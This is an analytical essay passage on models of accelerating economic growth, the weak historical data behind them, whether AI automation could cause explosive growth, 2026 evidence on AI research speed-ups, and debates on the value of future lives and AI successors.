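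A forecast of infinite output reflects the equation more than the world. Roodman also reads it as a sign that the human economy is unstable, rather than as a literal prediction. The economy could grow enormously, most plausibly because of AI, or it could collapse. When Roodman extended a related model to include natural resources that economic activity depletes, output in the model shot up and then fell to zero.

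On a smooth hyperbolic curve, the time left before the curve reaches infinity is 1 / (B × g), where g is the current growth rate. With B at 0.55, the world economy would have had to be growing at 6.5 percent a year in 2019 for the curve to reach infinity 28 years later, in 2047. It had doubled between 2000 and 2019, which is about 3.7 percent a year, and at that rate the formula gives a date near 2068. The dates differ because Roodman's equation calculates the growth rate from the size of the economy, without using its recent growth.

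Roodman also tested the model by fitting it only to data up to 1700. Actual output in 1820 was at the 95th percentile of the simulated histories. The figures for 1870 and 1913 were also above the 90th percentile, even after each refit, and the four figures since 1990 were all low. If the equation were right, high and low results would be scattered at random. Three high results in a row, followed later by four low ones, suggest that the nineteenth century broke with the past and that something has held growth back since.

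### What the early figures are made of

Roodman's series starts at $1.6 billion in 10,000 BC. That figure multiplies two estimates, not measurements: a population of 4 million and an income of $400 per person per year, which is the economic historian Angus Maddison's figure for bare subsistence in 1990 dollars.

Roodman relied on a 1978 atlas by Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones for the population figures. They had some evidence, such as Roman and Chinese censuses and the number of people a given kind of farming can feed. They write, in a passage quoted by Open Philanthropy, that "we haven't just pulled numbers out of the sky. Well, not often." Different sources rarely disagree by more than 30 percent about world population, but this agreement is less reassuring because their authors have copied and adjusted one another's figures.

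Income per person is even harder to estimate. For dates before 1500 where Maddison gives no figure, Roodman assumed income rose and fell with population. Historians think average income in Europe rose after the Black Death because fewer people shared the same land, but world income per person in Roodman's series falls from $551 in 1300 to $541 in 1400.

One database gives the uncertainty in population as plus or minus 100 percent for 10,000 BC, 75 percent for AD 1, 25 percent for 1700 and 1 percent for 2000. Roodman used these ranges to give the oldest figures about a third as much weight as modern ones. But weighting doesn't correct a figure that is wrong. Hanson's figure of half a million people around 750,000 BC comes from a 1984 article by the anthropologist Kenneth Weiss. Roodman multiplied the area and population density given in that article and got 9.65 million, about nineteen times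 as many. When Roodman wrote to him about it, Weiss readily assumed that the article contained an error.

### Steady acceleration or a few jumps

In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020), Ben Garfinkel argues that data this poor can't show whether growth sped up steadily for thousands of years or jumped once, around the industrial revolution. A well-known 1993 paper by the economist Michael Kremer supports steady acceleration, but as far as Garfinkel could tell, its population figures from 10,000 BC to 400 BC all go back to a single speculative paragraph in an older book.

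The AI researcher Paul Christiano disagreed with much of Garfinkel's argument, but in the discussion below it he gave a calculation that shows how much can depend on a single estimate. Suppose population grew fivefold between AD 1 and 1700. At the same rate, it would have grown about 13,000-fold in the 10,000 years before AD 1. The usual estimates imply that it grew only about 50-fold in that period, from 4 million people to about 200 million. So growth must have been much slower before AD 1, and it sped up long before industry.

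Suppose the estimate for AD 1 is too low and population only doubled between then and 1500. The same calculation then gives about 100-fold growth over the earlier 10,000 years. With data this rough, 100-fold and 50-fold are hard to tell apart, so there is no longer evidence for an early acceleration. A correction of this size is well within the 75 percent uncertainty for AD 1.

Garfinkel also fitted an equation like Roodman's to population before 1700 and got an exponent between about −0.2 and 0.5. That range includes zero, so plain exponential growth also fits the data. Archaeologists' counts of radiocarbon-dated remains, a rough stand-in for population, were if anything weak evidence against steady acceleration. But Garfinkel thought there was about a one-in-three chance that these counts are useless for this question.

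Garfinkel leans towards a one-off jump for other reasons. Most economic historians describe the growth that way. The industrial revolution also began in Britain, while China, with around thirty times as many people, made little technological progress in the same period. If population size drove growth, the industrial revolution would have been more likely to begin in China.

Roodman replied that Garfinkel was mostly testing the wrong value of the exponent B. Kremer had found B close to 1, and much of Garfinkel's evidence counts against 1. But growth accelerates towards infinity with any B above 0, including Roodman's own 0.55. Garfinkel accepted this, and explained that the radiocarbon data could perhaps distinguish 0 from 1 but were too rough for finer distinctions.

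Roodman's other complaint was that Garfinkel had no explicit statistical model. Any curve will fit any data if the author can call every gap between them an error. Roodman's example is that even the Manhattan skyline would fit population history this way. To compare two curves fairly, an author has to say beforehand what the errors should look like, usually that they are independent of one another, and then check whether they do. Garfinkel also agreed with this, but doubted that refined statistics could reveal much from such bad data.

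Roodman is right about the method, but the runs of high and low results show that his own model fails the check. He acknowledged this and called it "quite plausible" that growth accelerates in episodes. Christiano was less willing to give up the idea of steady acceleration. A series of separate exponentials has more constants to adjust, so it should fit better even if it is wrong, but Christiano thought it did badly on the period since 1500, where the data are best.

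The dispute matters less for the future than it might seem to. Garfinkel himself reckons that if growth has jumped twice, with farming and with industry, a simple extrapolation puts the chance of at least one more jump above 50 percent. But the extrapolation doesn't indicate when that jump would come, so it lends little support to a jump in this century. Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth*, part of a series arguing that this century may be the most important one, calls the past data a "reasonable (though ambiguous)" fit with accelerating growth. That seems about right for the data since 1500 and too favorable for earlier data.

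### Checks for any growth curve

Dropping the earliest points shows whether the forecast depends on the worst data. Roodman's date does not depend on them much. Adding three estimates from before 10,000 BC moves it from 2047 to 2041, and raising or lowering all the figures by their stated uncertainty moves it to 2043 or 2050. Other results are more sensitive. In one version that starts in 1 million BC, about 98 percent of simulated histories never take off, whereas nearly all that start in 10,000 BC do.

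The forecaster can hold out the latest points, fit the curve to data up to some past year, and compare its forecast with what came next. When Roodman stopped the series in 2000, the median date for the curve to reach infinity was 2031. Adding data through 2019 pushed it back sixteen years, to 2047. De Long's figures, also stopped in 2000, gave 2022, which has already passed. The two-figure method for population gives 2033 from the populations of 1900 and 1960, but 2093 from those of 2000 and 2020. A date that keeps moving later is a strong sign that the acceleration has stopped, at least for now.

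Hanson also ran this check, using only data up to 1900. The plain sum forecast that world product would grow 35-fold by 2000, and it grew 37-fold. The CES version forecast 22-fold growth, yet Hanson preferred it, and the forecast of a doubling time of one or two weeks depends on that version. Both versions overestimate growth from 2000 to 2019, when world product only doubled. The plain sum implies growth of about 2.4-fold for that period, and the CES version about 2.7-fold.

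A curve can pass this check and still fail to predict what comes next. Von Foerster and his colleagues calculated that, with the population figures of their times, Charlemagne could have predicted their doomsday to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. The forecast seemed to be getting more accurate, but population growth peaked eight years after they published it.

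**Changing the functional form** shows how much a forecast depends on the choice of equation. The dependence is strong if two equations fit the past about equally well but give very different futures. Hanson's two versions have average errors of 1.8 and 1.7 percent, yet their forecasts for the next doubling time range from nine days to four years. Forecasts can also depend on the quantity being fitted. When Roodman fitted the same equation to population instead of world product, the median date for reaching infinity moved from 2047 to 2175. When he fitted it to world product per person, the typical simulated history reached infinity by 6600 BC.

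A growth forecast is easier to check if readers identify in advance what would disprove it. In 1960 a reader could have noted that the doomsday equation requires the population growth rate to keep rising. That condition had failed by the mid-1970s, long before the population totals looked wrong. For Roodman's curve to hold, world product must reach about $500 trillion by 2037, nearly seven times its 2019 level. The curve also implies growth of almost 70 percent between 2019 and 2026. The real figure is probably a little over 20 percent, and the pandemic explains only a small part of the difference.

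Hanson's forecast of a new growth mode is much harder to disprove. In his worked example, the new mode raises the world growth rate by only 6 percent in the first year anyone could notice it, for instance from 3 percent a year to 3.2. Within six years, the economy has grown by a larger factor than it did in the previous two million years. Ordinary growth figures today are therefore weak evidence against such a jump, and they could never give much warning of one.

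## Finding what could cause an AI-driven stage

The leading candidate for the cause of an AI-driven stage is a feedback loop between people and ideas. It ran for thousands of years and then broke down, and AI might restore it. Growth curves don't identify a cause for such a stage.

### More people, more ideas

Michael Kremer described the loop in *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993). Ideas are unusual in that any number of people can use the same one at once, and the loop depends on this. For example, farmers everywhere can use a better plough design at the same time, even though each plough can work only one field at a time. A larger population contains more potential inventors, and everyone can use what they invent.

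In simple form, the model has three equations:

output: Y = A × L^α

income: Y / L = subsistence

ideas: growth rate of A = c × L

Here A is the level of technology, L is the population and c is a constant. α is below 1 because the amount of land is fixed, so each extra farmer adds less than the one before. The income equation comes from Malthus. Whenever income rises above subsistence, more children survive, and the larger population brings income back down.

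If α is 2/3, the equations for output and income make population proportional to the cube of A, so technology 1 percent better supports about 3 percent more people. The ideas equation implies that twice as many people improve technology twice as fast. The growth rate of population therefore doubles whenever population doubles, which is the hyperbolic pattern von Foerster found.

Kremer also compared regions that had lost contact with one another. At the end of the last ice age, rising seas separated Eurasia and Africa from the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and tiny Flinders Island. If people produce ideas, the larger regions should have advanced further by 1500. Eurasia and Africa were indeed ahead of the Americas, which were ahead of Australia, and the people of Flinders Island had died out. But five regions are a small sample, and they also differed in crops, animals and climate.

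### How falling birth rates broke the loop

From about 1880, families in the richest countries began to have fewer children as their incomes rose, so more output no longer led to more people. Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, uses this break to explain why growth in world product accelerated for most of the last 10,000 years, yet income per person in the leading economies has grown at a steady rate of roughly 2 percent a year since about 1900.

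Growth continued after the break because countries turned a rising share of their people into researchers. They needed to, because ideas were getting harder to find. Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (2023) quotes an estimate by Bloom and colleagues that the United States must double its research effort every 13 years just to keep income per person growing at a constant rate. Economists write this as:

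growth rate of A = c × R^λ / A^φ

R is research effort. A λ below 1 means researchers partly duplicate each other's work, and a larger φ means ideas get harder to find more quickly as technology advances. For steady growth, the right-hand side has to stay constant, which happens when technology grows at λ/φ times the growth rate of research effort. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, take a value of about 0.32 for λ/φ from Bloom and colleagues. With that value, if research effort grows 5 percent a year, technology improves 1.6 percent a year.

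If research effort stops growing, technological progress slows towards zero. If the population stayed constant, research effort would eventually have to stop growing, because at most everyone could become a researcher. Davidson therefore treats long stagnation as a serious possibility, alongside explosive growth.

### Output that buys researchers

If an AI could do a researcher's whole job, people could buy research effort directly. More ideas would bring more output, which would pay for more AI researchers, which would produce more ideas. Raising and educating a human scientist takes about 25 years, while copying a trained AI takes minutes if there are computers to run it.

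Erdil and Besiroglu write output in such an economy as Y = A × K^β. K is capital, which now includes the computers that run AI workers, and β measures how strongly output responds to more capital. They keep the research equation above but assume that output funds R. Growth accelerates if β + λ/φ exceeds 1.

Suppose the economy doubles both its capital and its research effort. If β is 0.9, the extra capital multiplies output by 2^0.9, or 1.87, and the extra research eventually multiplies it by another 2^0.32, or 1.25. Output rises by a factor of about 2.3, which is enough to support more than another doubling of both. If β is 0.6, output rises by a factor of only 1.9, and the next doubling is harder to support than the last.

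The table shows how both economies grow from a starting rate of 5 percent a year. It uses Erdil and Besiroglu's simplified result that the growth rate is proportional to output raised to the power β + λ/φ − 1.

| Output (start = 1) | Growth if β = 0.9 | Years taken | Growth if β = 0.6 | Years taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0% | 0 | 5.0% | 0 |
| 10 | 8.3% | 36 | 4.2% | 51 |
| 100 | 13.8% | 58 | 3.5% | 111 |
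| 1,000 | 22.9% | 71 | 2.9% | 185 |

With β at 0.9, growth passes the 30 percent threshold for explosive growth after 76 years, and the curve reaches infinity after 91. With β at 0.6, diminishing returns keep slowing growth, although the economy still becomes very large. A rapid take-off needs a fast start as well as increasing returns. With β at 0.9 and initial growth of 20 percent a year, the curve would reach infinity in 23 years.

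### The case for explosive growth

In 2021 Davidson concluded that explosive growth by 2100 was plausible but far from certain. But in a survey that Davidson cites, all the economists thought it 90 percent likely that growth in income per person would average less than 5 percent a year up to 2100. The survey, however, showed them growth rates only for the twentieth century and did not mention advanced AI. In 2023 Erdil and Besiroglu put the odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century at about even.

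They also described a route that needs no new ideas. If the hardware to do one worker's job is cheap enough, AI workers can earn the money for more AI workers, and the workforce multiplies. They put the cost at about $15,000 per worker, based on an estimate that the human brain performs 10^15 operations a second. At that cost, growth exceeds 30 percent a year if the economy saves at least 20 percent of its output, which is a normal rate. If an AI needed ten times as much computation, however, the hardware would cost $150,000 at the same prices, and the economy would have to save everything it produced. Estimates of the brain's computation are uncertain by more than a factor of ten, so the calculation shows that this route is possible, but not that it is likely.

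Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, a survey revised in 2025, find that machines that can do all the work of production, including building more machines, raise growth dramatically under almost any standard assumptions. Automating research alone may or may not do so, which makes full automation the more reliable route. They add that full automation doesn't require a sudden advance in AI. As long as machines that can do every job are possible at some price, rising wages will eventually make them worth building.

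AI companies are automating coding and research before physical work, which is the less reliable order. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) reports that AI systems now write most of the code inside the companies that build them, and predicts that they will automate most AI research within a few years. Factories, mines and building sites still need people.

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse argue that research alone could be enough to cause an AI-driven stage. Human research effort grows by less than 5 percent a year, while AI's total cognitive work is growing more than 500 times faster than that of humans. Once the two totals are similar, MacAskill and Moorhouse expect AI to produce a century of technological progress in less than ten years. The comparison assumes that AI can replace human work across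 research, and not just do more of what it already does well.

Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, model several fields of research that help one another, as when better chips speed up software research. They combine this technological loop with the economic one, in which output pays for research. Each loop can make up for weakness in the other. In a simple simulation that automates all software research but only 5 percent of the work in other sectors, output heads for infinity within six years.

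### Tasks that resist automation

The main economic objection is that some tasks will remain hard to automate and hold back everything else. Jones (2026) points out in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that a desktop computer now has 100 million times as many transistors as people could use in the 1970s, but its owner is not 100 million times more productive. The computer inverts a matrix almost instantly, and then a person has to decide which matrix to invert next. Jones calls tasks like this decision "weak links".

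Their importance depends on the elasticity of substitution, written σ (sigma), which measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. When σ is below 1, every task is essential, and an infinite amount of one still gives only finite output. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, calculate what would happen if machines became infinitely productive at tasks that make up a share s of the economy. Output would be multiplied by:

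(1 / (1 − s))^(σ / (1 − σ))

Software is about 2 percent of US GDP. With σ at 0.5, infinitely productive software would raise GDP by 2 percent. Cognitive work that people could do remotely might be a third of GDP. With σ at 0.3, the value Jones and Tonetti prefer, making this work infinitely productive would raise GDP by less than a fifth.

This calculation assumes that everyone else's work stays the same. If the displaced workers moved into the remaining jobs and were equally good at them, the same model would give a gain of nearly half. That would be an enormous one-off boom, but not a new growth mode.

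Jones and Tonetti estimate that if American businesses had automated no new tasks after 1950, the country would have lost 87 percent of its later productivity growth. Machines improve at a given task at least 3 percentage points a year faster than people do, so productivity at a task grows faster once machines take it over. The evidence is weaker than these precise figures suggest, because Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT when each task became automated, a step they call "heroic". If the true rate of automation was half of ChatGPT's estimate, the gap in annual improvement between machines and people in the private business sector could be as small as 0.1 percentage points.

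They then simulate the future in two ways. If AI continues the pattern of American business since 1950, growth reaches only 2.5 percent a year by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13 percent higher than they would be without any acceleration. If every machine in the economy improves as fast as computers have, growth passes 6 percent by 2030 and approaches 10 percent by 2040. Income becomes infinite before 2060, unless people must always do some of the essential tasks.

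*Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) traces most of the gap between the two groups' forecasts to weak links. *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (Bayesian Investor, 2026) argues that automation will come sooner than Jones allows, and that growth will therefore reach at least 30 percent by 2040. This disagreement is about AI more than economics. Someone who expects machines to do every task by 2035 can accept the whole theory of weak links and still expect explosive growth, because no weak links would remain.

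The same logic applies inside an AI company. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) gives a formula for the most that a fixed human staff could multiply its research output if AI handled a share α of the tasks and computing power were unlimited: (1 − α)^(−1/(1−σ)). Automating the last few tasks raises this limit far more than automating the first half. With σ at 0.5, automating half the tasks multiplies research by at most 4, automating 90 percent by at most 100, and automating 99 percent by at most 10,000.

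Companies need to make AI more capable and also run more AI researchers on the same computers. In this model, these efficiency gains play the same role as population growth in Kremer's model. If progress in either capability or efficiency falls too far behind, growth slows.

### Land, energy and slow adoption

Physical resources limit growth less than people often suppose, at least at first. Trammell and Korinek put natural resources' share of income below 5 percent. In their model, long-run growth equals the rate of technological progress divided by the share of income that goes to things the economy can't make more of. Today those things include human labour, and their share is about two thirds, so technological progress of 1 percent a year gives growth of about 1.5 percent. If machines did all the work, the share would fall to the 5 percent that goes to land and other natural resources,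 and the same progress would give growth of 20 percent.

Energy limits would allow such an explosive stage to begin on Earth but would keep it short. Trammell and Korinek note that humanity uses less than one five-thousandth as much energy as sunlight delivers to the Earth's surface. If energy use rose in step with output, it would equal all of that sunlight after about 47 years of 20 percent annual growth.

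Time is also a physical limit, because each round of self-improvement involves training and testing a new system. Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* argues that super-exponential progress would probably end when developers can no longer shorten that cycle. This makes a curve that reaches infinity less likely, though progress could still be extremely fast when the acceleration stops.

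Adoption may be slower than any of this. *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, separates the invention of AI methods from the building of useful products and from their spread through the economy, which depends on how fast people, firms and laws can change. Factories took decades to benefit much from electricity, because owners first had to redesign their buildings and change how people worked. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to take decades to transform the economy too, however quickly the models improve.

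Early data are consistent with this. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (Ruan, 2026) cites a study by Humlum and Vestergaard, which found that workers adopted chatbots rapidly, with only small effects on earnings and hours. Ruan also describes the "productivity J-curve", in which firms that adopt a major technology first spend heavily on reorganising, which the statistics mostly miss, and the measured gains come later. Economists would therefore expect weak productivity figures early in a transformation, but they would also expect them if no transformation were coming.

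The argument from slow adoption is strong for hospitals, courts and power grids but much weaker for AI research, because AI companies can use a new model as soon as they have trained it, without any customer's permission. Narayanan and Kapoor could therefore be right about the economy for many years while AI itself improved very quickly.

### How much depends on exact values

Critics of growth models also complain that small changes in the assumptions produce completely different futures. In Jones and Tonetti's main model, for example, the outcome depends on one number, Φ (phi), which measures how strongly growth feeds on itself. If Φ is above 1, growth explodes, but if it is below 1, growth eventually settles at Φ × n / (1 − Φ), where n is the population growth rate.

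The business simulation has a Φ of 0.95 and population growth of 1 percent a year, which gives eventual growth of 19 percent a year. A Φ of 0.90 would give 9 percent, and 0.98 would give 49 percent, but no economist can measure Φ to within a few hundredths. If population stops growing, the formula gives zero growth for any Φ below 1. These long-run rates have little effect on the next few decades, because the simulated economy takes more than a century to get near them. The computer simulation has a Φ of 2.06, so a small error would not bring it below 1.

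The Foundation for American Innovation makes a similar complaint about Erdil and Besiroglu. In the simplest models of this type, growth dies out if β is slightly below 1 and explodes if it is slightly above 1. The complaint is only partly fair, because Erdil and Besiroglu get an explosion from any β above 0.68. But that threshold depends on the 0.32 estimated from human researchers, and the Foundation expects the returns to research to fall towards zero as AI researchers multiply, unless there is a major breakthrough.

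The conclusion would hold even if the returns were much lower. If land and resources take 5 percent of income, β is about 0.95 under full automation, and λ/φ only has to exceed about 0.05. The assumption of full automation is more doubtful. If human work still earns a fixed 20 percent of income, β is at most 0.75, and λ/φ has to stay above 0.25.

Another objection is that increasing returns in one business may not add up to increasing returns for the whole economy. The Foundation's example is a pizzeria that gets more productive as it makes more pizza, but whose customers eventually tire of pizza and want hamburgers. Knowing how to make pizza doesn't help much with hamburgers. The objection is a good one against models with only one kind of idea, but it is weaker against AI researchers who can switch fields.

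### Evidence from 2026

Mathematics gives the clearest evidence that AI can do research. OpenAI gave an unreleased model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each, according to Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026). In October it posted solutions or progress on 372 of them. But mathematics has unusually few weak links, because a mathematician needs no laboratory, patients or factory, and a computer can check many of the proofs. Progress in mathematics shows what AI can do when little else slows the work, and drug development could remain much slower.

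Inside AI companies, the gains are large but uneven. Anthropic reports that its contributors merge eight times as much code a day as before AI. In METR's *Notes*, Thomas Kwa analyzes this report and argues that individual researchers are more than twice as productive as a result. An eightfold gain in productivity is much less certain, because researchers also have to choose experiments, wait for computers and interpret results.

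In pretraining, a model learns to predict text, and its "loss" measures how badly it predicts. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, plots this loss for OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5, tested on OpenAI's own code. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate for METR that loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast.

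The start of a research loop might look like this, but there is also an ordinary explanation. In *gw's Shortform*, LessWrong user gw argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of accumulated human research all at once, with far more computing power. If gw is right, loss should soon return to a slower decline as the backlog runs out, whereas a loop driven by AI research should keep it falling fast.

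Other measures don't show the same break. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) ("METR proposes an explanation for the gap between OpenAI's perplexity and the capability measures") reports that two broad indices of AI capability have stayed on trend. METR tentatively attributes the gap to differences in how well models use a longer output to work on a problem. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, adds that loss leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to solve science problems and write code. Progress in those skills can therefore speed up without any change in loss. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds an earlier acceleration on three of four measures, around the time companies began training models to reason at length.

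The economic figures are much less dramatic. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (November 2026), the economist Jason Furman estimates that building data centres has so far raised US GDP by about 0.3 percent, which is less than two months of growth at the normal US rate. Much of the spending goes on imported equipment, which adds nothing to US output. Furman's estimate rises to about 0.6 percent when he includes the effects of the stock market boom.

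Neither figure measures what AI produces. Construction adds to GDP even if the finished building is useless. Furman looked for productivity gains separately and found them "debatable and not large". On this evidence, AI may have started speeding up AI research, but the part of the loop in which it raises output across the economy has not begun.

### Forecasts of different milestones

In November 2026, Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, gave a provisional 65 percent chance that "Minimal AGI" will arrive before 2028, Digg reported. Legg uses the term for an artificial general intelligence that can do the kinds of cognitive tasks people can typically do. A panel organised by the Forecasting Research Institute seems to disagree. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), the median date is 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters, who are people with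 excellent records in forecasting competitions.

The panel forecast when AI will outperform professionals at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, assuming this happens this century. That is much harder than Legg's milestone of matching a typical person. AI would have to beat leading tax lawyers, for example, and the milestone isn't reached until AI has met this standard in every such occupation. Legg and the panel could both be right, with the two milestones about twenty years apart.

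The panel also answered first, in April and May, before most of the year's mathematical results, and might give earlier dates now. Legg answered after many of those results, but he helps run a company that is trying to build AGI and may be too optimistic about his own work. Neither forecast gives a date for a new economic stage. Growth could stay ordinary for years after Legg's milestone, according to the theory of weak links. The panel's milestone would remove many more weak links, but not those in physical work.

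### What would show that a new stage had begun

What could cause an AI-driven stage depends on which feature separates the stages. In slides for the Bank of England, Korinek divides economic history by what is scarce. Scarce land limited growth in the Malthusian age, and scarce labour has limited it in the industrial age. In an age of AI, the economy could reproduce labour as easily as machines. This definition has the advantage of identifying a cause, so an observer knows where to look.

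One possible cause is AI speeding up AI research. Companies are now adding staff, money and computers as well as better AI, so faster progress could come from any of these. If progress kept accelerating for several years after spending on people and computers had levelled off, that would be much stronger evidence that AI was driving it. If progress slowed as soon as spending did, AI would be a useful research tool, but its improvement would not yet be self-sustaining.

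In the wider economy, one sign of an AI-driven stage would be American income per person growing by at least 5 percent a year for five years, other than in a recovery from recession. It has grown by about 2 percent a year for 150 years. Labour's share of income should also fall steeply, since Trammell and Korinek find that it falls towards zero in nearly every model in which machines replace workers. If that share fell without faster growth, it would mean only that owners of capital were receiving a larger share of income.

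Korinek also lists the flow of money, chips, talent and energy into AI as an initial symptom of take-off. That flow is already very large, but it reflects what investors expect. Their expectations have been wrong before, as when they put large sums into railways in the 1840s and telecommunications in the 1990s.

The best evidence against an AI-driven stage would be ten more years of 2 percent growth after AI passed the panel's test. That would mean expert AI in every office job was not enough to speed up growth, and that physical work, regulation or human preferences mattered more. It would not rule out a later explosion, because in Jones and Tonetti's business simulation, an economy that eventually explodes and one that eventually stagnates look the same for 75 years.

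None of these economic signs would give an early warning of danger. Jones argues that weak links slow the benefits of AI but may speed up its risks, because someone who wants to do damage needs to break only one link. An AI superhuman at software engineering but ordinary at everything else might add little to GDP and still help someone attack the financial system or a virology lab.

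## Deciding what the next stage would be worth, and to whom

Even if explosive growth were certain, it would still be unclear how much the growth was worth, and to whom. Writers who put a very high value on the next stage usually appeal to compounding income, the number of people who could live in the future, or the worth of AI systems that might succeed humanity. Each of these can support either haste or caution, because the more valuable the future is, the worse it would be to lose it.

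### Compounding growth

Tyler Cowen argued for growth in his book *Stubborn Attachments* and summarised the argument in an essay for Cato Unbound (2019). Economists struggle to judge a policy that helps some people and harms others. Cowen starts with a comparison he thinks is easy, between Denmark today and Denmark in 1930. He argues that life in a much richer society is better for almost everyone. If so, people should choose faster growth, because it leads to much greater wealth.

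Small differences in growth lead to large differences in income over time. Cowen writes that if the United States had grown one percentage point a year more slowly from 1870 to 1990, its living standard in 1990 would have been the same as Mexico's. Two extra percentage points of growth a year triple income after 55.5 years.

Cowen would maximise only "sustainable" growth, within the limits of absolute human rights. In Conversations with Tyler's *Rob Wiblin interviews Tyler on Stubborn Attachments (BONUS)* (2018), Wiblin asked why he focused on speeding up growth rather than stopping it from falling to zero. Cowen replied that growth and stability usually go together, since richer countries can defend themselves and pay for science. He also said that earlier drafts had much more on existential risk, but he cut it because other books covered the subject. A review from the Cato Institute's *Stubborn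 Attachments* page criticises the book for leaving "sustainability" largely undefined. This gap matters little for most economic policies, but the main dispute about AI is whether very fast growth would be sustainable.

Cowen's argument also assumes a fairly short future. He told Wiblin that he expects about 10 billion people to live on Earth for centuries, but not for 50,000 years. In a seminar summarised in the Foresight Institute's *Tyler Cowen, George Mason University, Stubborn Attachments*, he accepted that existential risk far outweighs growth over extremely long periods.

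Economic growth could not keep compounding through a very long future. At 2 percent a year for 10,000 years, output would grow by a factor of about 10^86, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Growth would have to be close to zero for most of that future, so its value would depend mainly on how many people lived in it and how well they lived.

### The number of future lives

In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) estimated how many people that could be. The Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, has about 10^13 stars. Bostrom assumed that advanced technology could get 10^42 computer operations a second from each star, and that simulating a human mind takes about 10^17 operations a second. The supercluster could then support 10^38 simulated lives at once. If each lasts a century, every second of delay in settling the supercluster means about 10^29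 fewer lives. If we count only biological humans, with 10 billion around each star, each second of delay still means more than ten trillion fewer lives.

Bostrom concluded from this that reducing existential risk matters more than speed, although it looks like an overwhelming argument for speed. Galaxies last for billions of years, and people today could delay settling them by decades at most. If a future of constant value lasts a billion years, a delay of 10 million years loses 1 percent of it, and so does one extra percentage point of extinction risk. Bostrom therefore calculated that cutting existential risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of more than 10 million years.

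The conclusion follows from any view, utilitarian or not, that adds up the value of good lives and counts distant ones as much as near ones. But the delay has to make the world safer, because a delay that leaves the risk unchanged loses all those lives without any benefit. The meaning of "astronomical waste" has since changed along with the argument. According to the forum entry *Astronomical waste*, people who use the phrase today usually mean the value lost by never reaching such a future, not the value lost by reaching it late.

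### If only existing people count

On a person-affecting view, those 10^29 lives a second don't count, because nobody is worse off for never having existed. In the same paper, Bostrom estimated that the loss from sudden extinction would, on this view, be about forty years of life for each of the six billion people alive when he wrote. That is a terrible loss, but he thought it comparable to the losses from poverty, hunger and disease.

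Speed matters much more on this view. If advanced technology could stop ageing, people alive today might live extremely long lives, but only if it arrived before they died. Bostrom thought it unwise to put the chance of such a breakthrough in our lifetimes below 1 percent. Someone who cares only about existing people therefore has to balance the risk that those people die of old age against the risk of a catastrophe. Bostrom calculates this balance in detail in his 2026 paper on the timing of superintelligence.

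Cowen and Wiblin discussed an awkward consequence of the person-affecting view, using an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit. Suppose a country buries nuclear waste that kills millions of people several generations later. The burial also changes when couples meet and conceive, so the victims would never have been born without it. If their lives were worth living, a strict person-affecting view implies that the burial harmed none of them. Few people accept this conclusion, which is a good reason not to rest a case for haste on the strict view alone.

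The impersonal view has awkward consequences too. If only total well-being matters, and the same resources could support many more contented digital minds than humans, then humans should apparently make way for them. *Eigenism* (2026) presents this as a reason to reject utilitarianism, but some people like the idea of non-human successors.

### Non-human successors

Bostrom's estimate for simulated minds is 10^15 times as large as his estimate for biological ones, so most of the value in his larger figure depends on whether digital minds would have experiences, which nobody knows.

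Robin Hanson defends AI successors by arguing that they are literally our descendants, an argument that doesn't depend on how many of them there are. In *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children* (Quillette, 2023), he defines people's "genes" as whatever shapes their behaviour and that of their descendants. He says most human genes in this sense have been cultural for at least ten thousand years. People are now training AIs to share human culture, including humour, friendship, law and art, and those AIs will pass it on to the AIs they help build. Hanson concludes that evolution favours instincts to support these descendants, however strange they are.

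He compares fear of AI to a proposal to keep everyone on Earth because settlers in space might one day outnumber those who stayed. He argues that it makes no sense to take Earth's side against the settlers before any exist.

But natural selection is a poor guide to what is right, since in some species it favours killing a rival's young. Hanson's claim about inheritance is partly a prediction. A system trained on human writing can produce jokes and declarations of friendship, but that doesn't show that it values either, or that its successors would. The comparison with space also leaves out the main worry, that AI could displace humans. Space settlers could live elsewhere without displacing anyone on Earth.

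Hanson's comparison with future humans is a better argument. AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* reports that he doesn't expect AI to destroy much more of the future's value than other scenarios would. Human values also change over the centuries, and the people of the year 3000 might horrify us. Someone who objects to AI successors only because their values would be strange should object to distant human descendants for the same reason.

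Dwarkesh Patel partly agreed with this when he interviewed Richard Sutton. Patel pointed out that we would not want to hand power to a future generation of Nazis, even though they would be human. Kinship is therefore not enough to make a successor good, whether human or artificial. Sutton said it seems to be our choice whether to see AIs as our offspring and be proud of them. People can choose how they feel about AIs, but calling an AI their child won't make its life go well or make it treat others decently. Patel preferred to think in terms of upbringing, in which parents don't plan their children's careers but do try to teach them honesty and restraint.

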